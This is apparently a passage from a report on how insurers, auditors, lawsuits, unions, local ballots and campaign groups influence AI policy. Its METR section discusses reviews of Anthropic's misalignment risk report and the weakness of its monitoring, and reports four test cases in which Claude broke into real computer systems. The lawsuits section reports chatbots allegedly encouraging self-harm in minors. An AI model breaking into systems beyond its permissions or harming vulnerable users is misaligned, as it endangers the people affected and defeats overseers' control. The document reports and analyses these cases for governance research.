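Insurers asked for these forms, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* (Verisk is ISO's parent company). They need state regulators' permission to use them, and Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers apply. But insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion. The insurer AIG told the Wall Street Journal, whose report the Hindustan Times carried, that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is still silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. The number of exclusions filed by mid-2026, 2,369, therefore measures how many insurers want the power to exclude AI, but is a poor measure of how many customers have lost cover. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*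 predicts that exclusions will spread to other types of policy, including the cover that protects directors from lawsuits.

Insurance buyers have one strong ally in Marsh, the largest insurance broker. In October 2026 it wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed exclusions. Marsh can make that threat credible because it places business for thousands of customers, whereas a single customer has little leverage over an insurer.

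A few insurers sell policies for AI. Underwriters often set the price by running simulations to see how often a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up backed by the Lloyd's of London market, wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and ties its cover to an audit against it, which gives companies a reason to meet the standard. The cover can be narrow, though. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that apply only to a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. Read literally, that exclusion could apply to most large language models.

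Insurers also don't yet know which conditions to impose. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, says that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Kenneally has a commercial interest in making those controls look inadequate, but the claim is plausible, since a firewall can't stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

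Unlike most businesses, the largest developers want more AI cover than they can get. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says they would buy billions of dollars' worth, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers are able to pay, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company also discloses uncapped promises to compensate others and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance didn't fully cover.

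Insurers have less influence over the companies whose models could do the most damage, because their policies cover only a small share of the possible liabilities. If a developer faces $10 billion in possible liabilities and holds a $50 million policy, it would lose only 0.5% of the protection it needs if the insurer withdrew, so it won't redesign a model to keep the policy.

### Do insurers act as regulators?

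The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of a regulator's work, and sometimes do it better. Insurers collect accident data, lose money when they misjudge a risk, and can reward caution with lower premiums. A government agency usually has weaker incentives to get the details right.

Steam boilers are the standard historical example of insurers inspecting what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began in Connecticut in 1866, when boilers often exploded. It inspected boilers before insuring them and learned from the failures it saw. Boilers suited this approach unusually well because they failed often enough to provide data, an inspector could see corrosion, and one explosion didn't set off others across the country. Even so, after forty years of private inspection, Massachusetts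 found it necessary to write a boiler code in 1907, following an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton that killed 58 people.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to prevent losses. An insurer that pays for research into safer practices can't easily stop competitors from copying the results. A customer that becomes safer can also switch to a cheaper insurer the following year.

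Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and the evidence favours those who doubt that insurers govern risk well. The opinion piece on the OECD's site calls it a central motivator of better security but gives no data. *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), a research review by Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore, found that insurers rarely wrote basic security procedures into contracts and that their discounts gave customers only a marginal reason to improve. Many insurers became stricter after ransomware claims rose, for instance by requiring a second login step as well as a password. But they had to lose a lot of money first, and waiting for losses would be a bad way to learn about AI if the first large one is a catastrophe.

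Exclusions are also a poor substitute for rules. They leave a company free to carry on, and they give it a reason to be careful only if it knows about them. Kenneally says many companies have lost AI cover without realising it. Even a company that knows may not be careful enough. A start-up with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the risk of a $10 million claim gives it no more reason to be careful than the risk of a $1 million one.

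Insurers could therefore plausibly regulate businesses that use AI for routine tasks, where errors are frequent, fairly small and easy to count. They have much less control over frontier developers, though David Sacks has suggested one way to give them more. If a company signed the White House's voluntary safety pact and someone reported a safety problem internally, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the company's directors for the consequences. This could influence directors more than a threat to the company's cover, because their own money would be at risk. It could also discourage staff from putting safety problems in writing.

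### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor sees

An audit can influence a developer even when no money is at stake, by giving customers, legislators or the public a reason to distrust the developer. The audit's value depends on the auditor being free to find and publish problems.

In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess (The Straits Times,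 *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture appears not to meet that condition. Anthropic says that in the long run the money for evaluations should come from a common pool or from governments.

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Sacks and other critics still question its independence because it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic also chose METR, as it chose Accenture, and a developer that can choose its evaluators can avoid those it expects to be critical.

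Outside evaluators have had to bargain with AI companies for access. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the better terms that Anthropic announced for METR within days. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The Reuters report may have helped METR, but a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had already become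 more open.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR published its first review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report five days later, though it had done the work under older, weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments.

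Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions in a setting where the damage could be catastrophic. It rates this risk as low, based on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The previous report rated the risk as "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

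METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

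A researcher who coded audits as "agree" or "disagree" would record this one as an endorsement, which would be badly misleading. If the risk is low only because the models are limited, the verdict no longer applies once a more capable model arrives, so an auditor's reasons are better evidence than the rating.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show what happens when the two disagree more openly.

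| Section and version of the report | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| AI automating research, February | The report and some non-public material | The report didn't adequately support a "very low" rating |
| Misalignment, August | The internal report only | Risk probably low, on inadequate evidence |
| AI automating research, August | A private version and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

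METR expected Anthropic to revise its text after METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and published both the original and updated versions of the review. By August the risk rating had risen from "very low" to "low". METR's objection may have contributed, but Anthropic's models had also become more capable.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much deeper access than its October review, but Anthropic redacted parts of it. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The October review had no redactions, probably because METR had learned less that Anthropic wanted to protect. The number of redactions is therefore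 a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

Nothing obliged Anthropic to act on either disagreement. A listed company can't file its annual accounts without an accountant's report, but no law requires METR's approval before a release. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will check only whether a developer followed its own framework. Auditors also have few agreed rules to apply. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardised claims about risk and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might undermine human control.

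METR's clearest effect on Anthropic came before METR had reached any verdict. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the discovery as a direct result of preparing to share transcripts with METR. That makes it much better evidence of influence than a change in wording after a review.

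### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers against them. Joining would be voluntary. As an incentive, developers that joined would get protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Several bodies would compete, so that different approaches to oversight could be tried side by side.

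One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Suppose a strict certifier would require $30 million of safety work and a lenient one $5 million, and both certificates give the same legal protection, worth $500 million. Choosing the lenient certifier saves $25 million. Ball's answer is that the government would review the certifiers and could withdraw the licence of one that ignored violations. If choosing the lenient certifier carries a 2% chance of losing the protection, the expected loss is $10 million and the developer still chooses it. At 10%, the expected loss is $50 million and the strict certifier is the better choice. The safeguard therefore depends on how often the government would withdraw a licence, and it weakens if developers can quickly move to another certifier.

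In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment on environmental audits of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, but it is still good evidence against letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors.

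Ball's scheme could also weaken insurers. If developers can't be sued for misuse, they have less need for insurance against it, and insurers have less reason to inspect them.

### Measuring the effect of an exclusion or an audit

Exclusions usually take effect when a policy renews, so a company that renews in January can lose its AI cover almost a year before one that renews in December. Researchers can estimate the effect of exclusions by comparing the two groups. If, in the autumn, 47% of the January group test their AI agents before using them, against 42% of the December group, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. The comparison should include companies that kept their cover, because insurers may impose exclusions mainly on customers that already look careless. Researchers should also ask whether each company knew about its exclusion. A survey would need about 1,500 companies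 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. That is feasible for businesses that use AI, but not for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them.

For audits of those few developers, researchers can make comparisons within a company. They could list each weakness that METR identified and check six months later whether Anthropic had fixed it. Other experts would list weaknesses in parts of the risk report that no outsider had reviewed, and keep that list sealed until the same date. If Anthropic fixed 12 of 20 weaknesses (60%) in the reviewed sections and 4 of 16 (25%) in the others, the audit might account for the difference of 35 percentage points. That estimate would be too high if Anthropic had moved staff from the unreviewed problems to the reviewed ones. Researchers should count a fix only when the company's practice has changed, for example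 when its monitoring catches more planted violations, because rewriting a paragraph of the report takes almost no effort.

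## Campaign groups, unions, lawsuits and local opposition

Parents, screenwriters and people who live next to a planned data centre need a court, a strike, a ballot or public attention to get a response from a company or a government. Unlike insurers and auditors, who can offer cover or a favourable report, they usually have nothing that developers want.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and minors

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Google and the start-up Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of the chatbots. The suit alleged that the company neither alerted Garcia nor offered help when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Other families also sued, and several companies changed their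 products.

| Company | Pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia's suit, October 2024 | Suicide-prevention prompt and other limits, announced as the suit became public |
| OpenAI | Suit by the parents of a 16-year-old, August 26, 2025 | Parental controls, promised the same day and launched in September |
| Meta | Reuters' questions about internal chatbot rules, August 2025 | Removed passages that allowed romantic chats with children, before Reuters published |
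| Character.AI | More suits, a federal inquiry and a California law by mid-October 2025 | Ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, announced October 29, 2025 |

Press coverage preceded Meta's safety announcements, and the 2024 and 2025 lawsuits preceded the first ones from Character.AI and OpenAI. But safety features take more than a day to design, so some of the work must have begun before the suits. The suits probably affected the timing of those first announcements more than their content.

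The cause of Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats is less clear, but it was probably mainly the lawsuits. The company instead cited news reports and questions from regulators, but a defendant has reason not to credit its opponents. Journalists and officials had also learned much of what they knew from the families who sued, and according to the Los Angeles Times, the lawsuits prompted California politicians to write new chatbot bills. A federal judge had refused to dismiss Garcia's case in May 2025, so the company faced a real risk of losing.

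Character.ai's first safety changes don't seem to have been enough. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a suit by Kentucky's attorney general that includes harmful conversations from 2025, after those changes. Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, which is weak evidence that later changes worked better.

Lawsuits over social media suggest how much a single case can matter. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded one young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta could easily afford that, but thousands of similar claims were pending. If 3,000 plaintiffs each had a 30% chance of the same award, the expected cost would be $5.4 billion. In August Meta reached settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every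 US state and territory and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. The private lawsuits don't fully explain those settlements, because state attorneys general have powers that private plaintiffs lack.

This pressure works less well on a company with little money. Character.AI and Google settled several families' cases in 2026, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. It will shut down its platform if nobody makes a workable offer. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) cites revenue struggles as well as lawsuits, so the families' cases did not necessarily cause the bankruptcy.

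Disney had an easier time than parents who argue that a chatbot is a defective product. In 2025 it sent Character.AI a letter demanding that the company stop using Disney characters, and the company removed them. Money probably helped, but Disney also had clearer law on its side.

### The screenwriters' strike of 2023

The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, wanted to stop Hollywood studios from replacing its members with AI. Writers feared that studios would use AI to generate drafts and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less than original work, according to the Harvard law journal article *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023).

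This case has an unusually good baseline because the WGA (2023) published its demands beside the offers from the studios' association, the AMPTP, on the eve of the strike. The studios had rejected all three AI demands and offered only an annual meeting about technology.

| Demand | Contract of September 2023 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't write or rewrite scripts | Mostly met: AI text doesn't count as literary material, and studios can't make writers use AI | Nothing |
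| AI text can't be source material | Met for unpublished text: a writer who receives an AI draft gets paid as the first writer | Nothing |
| No training of AI on members' scripts | Not met: the union kept the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it | Written notice when a studio licenses scripts for training a commercial system, and a right to request talks |

Hollywood writers struck from May 2, 2023 until they reached a tentative deal with the studios on September 24, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios had wanted to leave AI until the 2026 negotiations, so the strike probably brought the AI rules forward by about three years.

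The strike accounts for only part of the difference between the offer and the contract. The studios said in the first days of the strike that the existing contract already reserved writing credit for people, so the union would have had some protection anyway. The WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023) and the AMPTP's timeline (2023) both date the studios' first new proposal after the strike began to August 11, four weeks after actors had also walked out. That proposal accepted that AI text isn't literary material, so the studios moved on a central demand while under pressure from both unions.

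The WGA valued its demands at $429 million a year, the studios' final offer before the strike at $86 million, and the eventual contract at $233 million. By this rough measure, the union moved the studios $(233-86)/(429-86) \approx 43\%$ of the way from their offer to its demands. It did better on AI, where it got most of what it wanted on two of its three demands, though nobody can put a reliable price on those clauses.

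### What later contracts added

In the 2026 talks, the writers and studios reached a deal in about three weeks without a strike, according to the Associated Press' *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026). WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that the union kept its 2023 protections. The new clause on training entitles the union to information and discussion, but not to a veto or guaranteed payment.

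The 2023 strike may have weakened the union's position. Its health plan lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024, partly because the strike reduced work, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). Another strike would have put the plan at greater risk, and the union made health funding its priority. The studios agreed to contribute another $280 million to the plan. They might have given more on AI if the union had asked for less on health, but only their private offers would be good evidence of that.

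Actors bargained over AI-generated performers in 2026. Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026) quotes a clause in which producers "do not intend" to replace human performers with synthetic ones unless the synthetic ones add "significant additional value". The contract does not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The union can negotiate over each planned use, so the clause's effect will depend on those negotiations. The directors' 2026 contract includes employer-paid training in new AI tools, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026).

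AI clauses are also spreading outside Hollywood. *It's Your Contract*, by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), reports that its journalists' union, the NewsGuild, had 58 contracts with AI language. By July 2026 the NewsGuild had 85 to 90, according to Allwork.Space's *Union contracts emerge as one of workers' strongest AI protections* (2026). Some of these clauses can be enforced. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news organisation Politico had broken the AI terms of its staff contract.

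Counting contract clauses doesn't measure their effect on workers. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey of union members. After adjusting for demographics, sector and union, members whose contracts covered automated management scored 0.55 points higher on a five-point scale for understanding the technology and 0.75 points higher for having a meaningful say over it. The clauses may not have caused these differences, because a strong union may win both a clause and a say at work, and members who know about a clause may follow workplace technology more closely. Unions represent 11.2% of American workers, and Equitable Growth (2026) found no comprehensive data on how many union members have such clauses.

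### Local votes on data centres

Residents can also shape AI policy by voting on local laws. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

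*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 27 successful measures against data centres and 13 failed measures in favour of them. Some of the measures would have helped developers, although CNBC described them as restrictions. Of the 40, 17 were full or partial bans, and nine were advisory, so they changed no law.

Campaigners could have affected these results by getting a question onto the ballot or by changing how people voted. The chance of a result against data centres is

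$$P = q \times v$$

where $q$ is the chance that the question reaches the ballot and $v$ the chance that voters then side against data centres. Suppose a campaign raises $q$ from 0.1 to 0.8 and $v$ from 0.90 to 0.95. $P$ rises from 0.09 to 0.76, a difference of 0.67 in Dahl's $M$. Collecting signatures without persuading anyone would still raise $P$ by 0.63. Persuasion without signatures would raise it by only 0.005.

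Real campaigns seem to have worked in much the same way. Citizens' petitions put 31 of the 38 measures known by September on the ballot, according to *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026). In Janesville, Wisconsin, a local group collected 3,927 valid signatures, 12 more than it needed to force a vote (*Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval*, Ballotpedia News, 2026).

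Most voters probably needed little persuading to oppose data centres. In an August survey, 75% of the public opposed them in their own communities, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) reports that between 65% and 82% of voters sided against data centres in four Ohio communities, roughly in line with the survey. Local governments, not petitioners, put seven of Byrne's 38 measures on the ballot, and voters favoured limits in those votes too.

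Dür and De Bièvre warn that a group looks more influential than it is when public opinion pushes in the same direction. This is a good reason not to credit the campaigners with the margins of victory, though people still had to gather the signatures. Public opinion was also not entirely independent of campaigning, since *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) cites $173 million of election advertising about data centres, almost all of it negative. The 41 places were not a random sample, because petitions succeed where opponents are already organised.

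Opponents of data centres in Ohio have had more trouble pursuing a statewide ban than local measures. A secretive land purchase in the village of Mt. Orab helped to start Conserve Ohio, a network of volunteers in nearly all of the state's 88 counties, according to KJZZ's *How a lifelong Republican came to lead the data center battle* (2026). The group was behind charter amendments in 10 communities. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that volunteers had collected about 150,000 signatures for the statewide ban since April but will probably need more than 459,000. The requirement is 10% of the votes in the last governor's race, so record turnout in November raised it from 413,387. This fits Olson's theory, since neighbours of a planned data centre have much more at stake, and so more reason to organise, than other Ohioans who dislike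 the idea.

Opponents have also moved between state legislatures and local ballots. Maine's legislature passed a temporary halt on large data centres in April, but the governor vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes local ballots as the alternative communities turned to after the veto, and eight Maine towns voted on measures in November. However, local ballot campaigns began before the veto, as Janesville's petition qualified in January.

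Local votes affect where companies build data centers more than how much they build. US capacity under construction grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026), and an analyst expected developers to take blocked projects elsewhere. If a town blocks a 100-megawatt project and 80 megawatts move to another state, national capacity falls by only 20 megawatts. State law often protects projects that already have approval, as National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains. Local opposition may even help some of the companies it targets, because owners of existing sites face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

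### Open letters, safety groups and the Pope

Experts and religious leaders often make requests they cannot enforce. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major lab agreed to stop, so the letter failed as measured by preference attainment.

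The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter had more effect on the political agenda than on the pause in AI development it called for. In April 2023, members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a letter that agreed with its call for urgent political attention, rejected some of its alarm, and asked for an international summit. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, had organised in May. Such direct evidence of influence is unusual, because politicians seldom name the advocates who influenced them. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, and the Parliament was already working on general-purpose models. The letter and the statement probably changed which risks politicians talked about, but the evidence that they changed the AI Act's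 obligations is much weaker.

The influence of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is harder to measure. This formal teaching letter concerns the protection of the human person in the age of AI, and the pope has moral authority that no company or research group can match. It could plausibly make politicians, especially Catholic ones, more willing to discuss limits on AI. But it appeared while public concern was already rising, and many of its readers had probably heard similar arguments elsewhere.

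A researcher could look for arguments or phrases that were rare in legislative debates before May 2026 and common afterwards. Their use by politicians who had never spoken about AI would be more informative than their use by those who already favoured regulation, who may just be quoting the Pope to support an existing position. Even then, a quotation would show influence on the debate, not on a law.

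Safety groups work on legislation more directly, by drafting and sponsoring bills, but Anthropic or OpenAI had often wanted the provisions that they won.

### Inclusion without influence

Campaign groups also take part in official consultations. Dür and De Bièvre's *Inclusion without Influence?* (2007) examines a similar case in European trade policy, where non-governmental organisations had won regular access to trade officials but largely failed to change the policy. Dür and De Bièvre attributed this to the groups' inability to affect politicians' chances of staying in office.

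Applying the same test to an AI consultation means setting aside every change that a more powerful participant also wanted. Suppose campaign groups make 40 requests and officials accept 10, a success rate of 25%. If companies or governments also asked for eight of those 10, only the other two, or 5% of the groups' requests, are good candidates for the campaigners' influence. The test may be too strict, since a campaign group could have persuaded a government to ask. But it prevents a group from claiming credit for a change that would have happened without it.

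The EU's Code of Practice passes the test on one important point, because its third draft tightened outside assessment against developers' wishes. Brazil may be another success. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, credits campaigners with pushing back against an early bill that favoured industry self-regulation. A more comprehensive bill replaced it, but Brazil has not yet enacted the new bill, and companies have increased their pressure on legislators. CIVICUS has an interest in crediting groups like its members, but the legislation did move in the direction campaigners wanted, which supports its account.

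International meetings look more like the trade case. In CIVICUS's *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool*, Federica Marconi, a researcher at Italy's Institute of International Affairs, distinguishes access from influence. Some forums exclude civil society. Others have formal channels for it, but governments don't have to act on what they hear. Marconi suggests that civil society groups also work through national delegations. This makes sense under the exchange model, because a government needs its own citizens' support more than an international body does.

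### Who pays the campaigners

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics charged that the money bought influence for a view of AI that put speculative catastrophes ahead of present harms and might favour large developers. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

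Horizon denied pushing a policy agenda. Fellows work for the offices that host them, and Congress has long accepted fellows paid by outside groups, including scientific societies. Defenders of the funding also argue that companies spend far more on lobbying, and that people who worry about catastrophic risk have no product to sell. These are reasonable replies to a charge of bribery, but weaker ones to the charge that a few donors decide which concerns have full-time staff. Fellows can influence policy in the way that Hall and Deardorff describe, by giving an office more capacity to do what it already wants.

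Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed the bill. This outcome doesn't suggest that funding secures legislation, though funders could still influence the agenda when a bill fails. Comparing groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one could test for this. If the two had similar priorities beforehand and the winners then moved towards the funder's, the money probably caused the change. If the winners' priorities didn't move, the money mainly amplified views they already held.

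Campaigners outside the safety field complain of being left out of this funding. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that money was plentiful in India for groups that worked on guardrails or with AI companies. For people who ask whether a sector needs AI at all, Verma said, "There is no money for that research." This is one person's account, but conflict-of-interest rules would not catch the selection effect it describes, because every funded group could be sincere.

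Furendal argues in *Non-State Actors and the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that neither advocacy groups nor companies have a democratic mandate to exercise public authority, though either may help create the conditions for democratic control. On this view, even an independently funded foundation that supports good policies still has to persuade people who do have a mandate.

### Who is missing

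Groups from poorer countries rarely get to take part in AI policymaking. In CIVICUS's survey of civil society organisations, only 17% tried to influence how governments or companies develop, use or regulate AI. About a third wanted to but did not. They described shortages of money and technical staff, expensive travel, visa rules, meetings in English and closed-door policymaking. A South Sudanese respondent blamed poor connectivity, which also keeps people out of online meetings. In some countries, groups feared retaliation for criticising government surveillance.

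Secrecy makes participation harder still, because a group can't easily object to a system it doesn't know exists. In the survey, 45% of respondents said that organisations using AI didn't disclose when or how they used it. After Argentina set up a security unit in 2024 with powers that include AI surveillance of social media, several groups filed freedom of information requests about it and got no answer.

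Studies of influence tend to leave out people who are also excluded from policymaking. Tallberg and colleagues left out replies from outside the EU, which was sensible for a study of European opinion, but people abroad also live with the products that EU rules affect. Groups that never submit a comment have no recorded position, so researchers can't measure their preference attainment.

A single scale from weak to strict regulation can also misrepresent the groups that do take part. Verma worries that Indian companies would abuse a lack of rules and that the government would use new powers to spy on people and restrict speech. A researcher who placed this position halfway between industry and the state would record a compromise between the two as a success for Verma, even though it could lead to both outcomes Verma fears.

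## Measuring influence where there are no votes or public records

Parliaments keep unusually good records of their disputes. A bill has a date and a sponsor, amendments show each change in the wording, and speakers give reasons under their own names. Recorded votes also show the margin by which a bill passed or failed. The Illinois Senate passed its frontier AI law by 52 votes to 5, so no lobbyist could have decided that vote by persuading one or two senators.

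Some venues that shape AI policy publish little about how they reach decisions. An agency usually publishes its proposal and its final rule but not the drafts in between. A drafting group may publish its drafts, as the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice did, without recording who asked for each sentence. Standards committees work by consensus, so outsiders can't tell how close an objection came to succeeding. Most contracts stay private. A company that holds back a model announces the decision but not the options it rejected. A researcher comparing what an actor wanted with what it got may therefore know only one of the two, or neither.

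### How closed venues hide influence

Sometimes outsiders don't even know who took part. Informal meetings that excluded observers came to dominate the UN talks on a plastics treaty, according to a campaigner quoted by Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. Centre for Financial Accountability's *Industry Presence Threatens Plastics Treaty Integrity at INC-5.2* (2025) reports a campaign group's count of at least 234 fossil fuel and chemical lobbyists registered for one session. Registration shows who could attend, but not who got into the informal meetings. Attendance lists can also hide people's roles. Klohn's *NGO Influence at UN Negotiations* (2012) reports that researchers consider a seat on a government's delegation the most influential position a non-governmental organisation (NGO) can have. Anyone in such a seat will probably be listed as a government delegate.

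Missing drafts can lead a researcher to compare the wrong texts. Before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, government negotiators met for six to eight weeks a year to prepare an agreement. *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* (Rietig, 2011) describes how heads of state then discarded the negotiators' extensive text and a small group of states drafted the Copenhagen Accord. Even a perfect measure of an NGO's influence on the negotiators' text would have revealed very little about its influence on the accord.

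Contract terms tend to become public when something goes wrong. Because the dispute went to court, outsiders know a good deal about the two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop from its Pentagon contract. A developer that quietly gave up the same restrictions would have no reason to disclose it. A study of public disputes will therefore overrepresent developers that resisted.

Officials may drop a proposal because they expect industry to object, sometimes before writing it down. The best evidence of this would be an early memo that lists an option and a later one that rejects it for that reason. Without such memos, a researcher can look at what happens when the likely objector leaves. If a ministry proposes stricter testing soon after the country's only large AI developer moves abroad, the ministry may have held back earlier because it expected the developer to object.

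Actors also choose which institutions to lobby, so studying only one can misstate their influence. *NGO participation in global governance institutions* (2019) covers 7,528 NGOs in 42 global bodies. The NGOs favoured bodies that offered them larger roles, whatever the income or political system of their home country. Suppose an AI company gets 2 of its 10 demands at an agency, then has the issue moved to a standards committee and gets 9 of the 10 there. A study of the agency alone would record a 20% success rate and leave out what the company gained at the committee.

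Proposals that officials never make are the hardest to study, and Dür points out that lists of the European Commission's proposals leave them out. Suppose a ministry considers ten AI rules. Developers stop four before they are published, then defeat two of the remaining six. In the public record, developers appear to have stopped two of six rules (33%), but they stopped six of ten (60%).

### What the available records reveal

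Several kinds of record fill some of these gaps.

| Record | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| EU meeting registers | Which organisations met senior officials, and when | The arguments they made; much contact with junior officials |
| US dockets | The proposed rule, the comments and the agency's replies | Contact before the proposal; whether a comment that the agency cites changed anything |
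| German lobby register | Many of the papers that lobbyists send to ministries | Conversations; what officials did with the papers |
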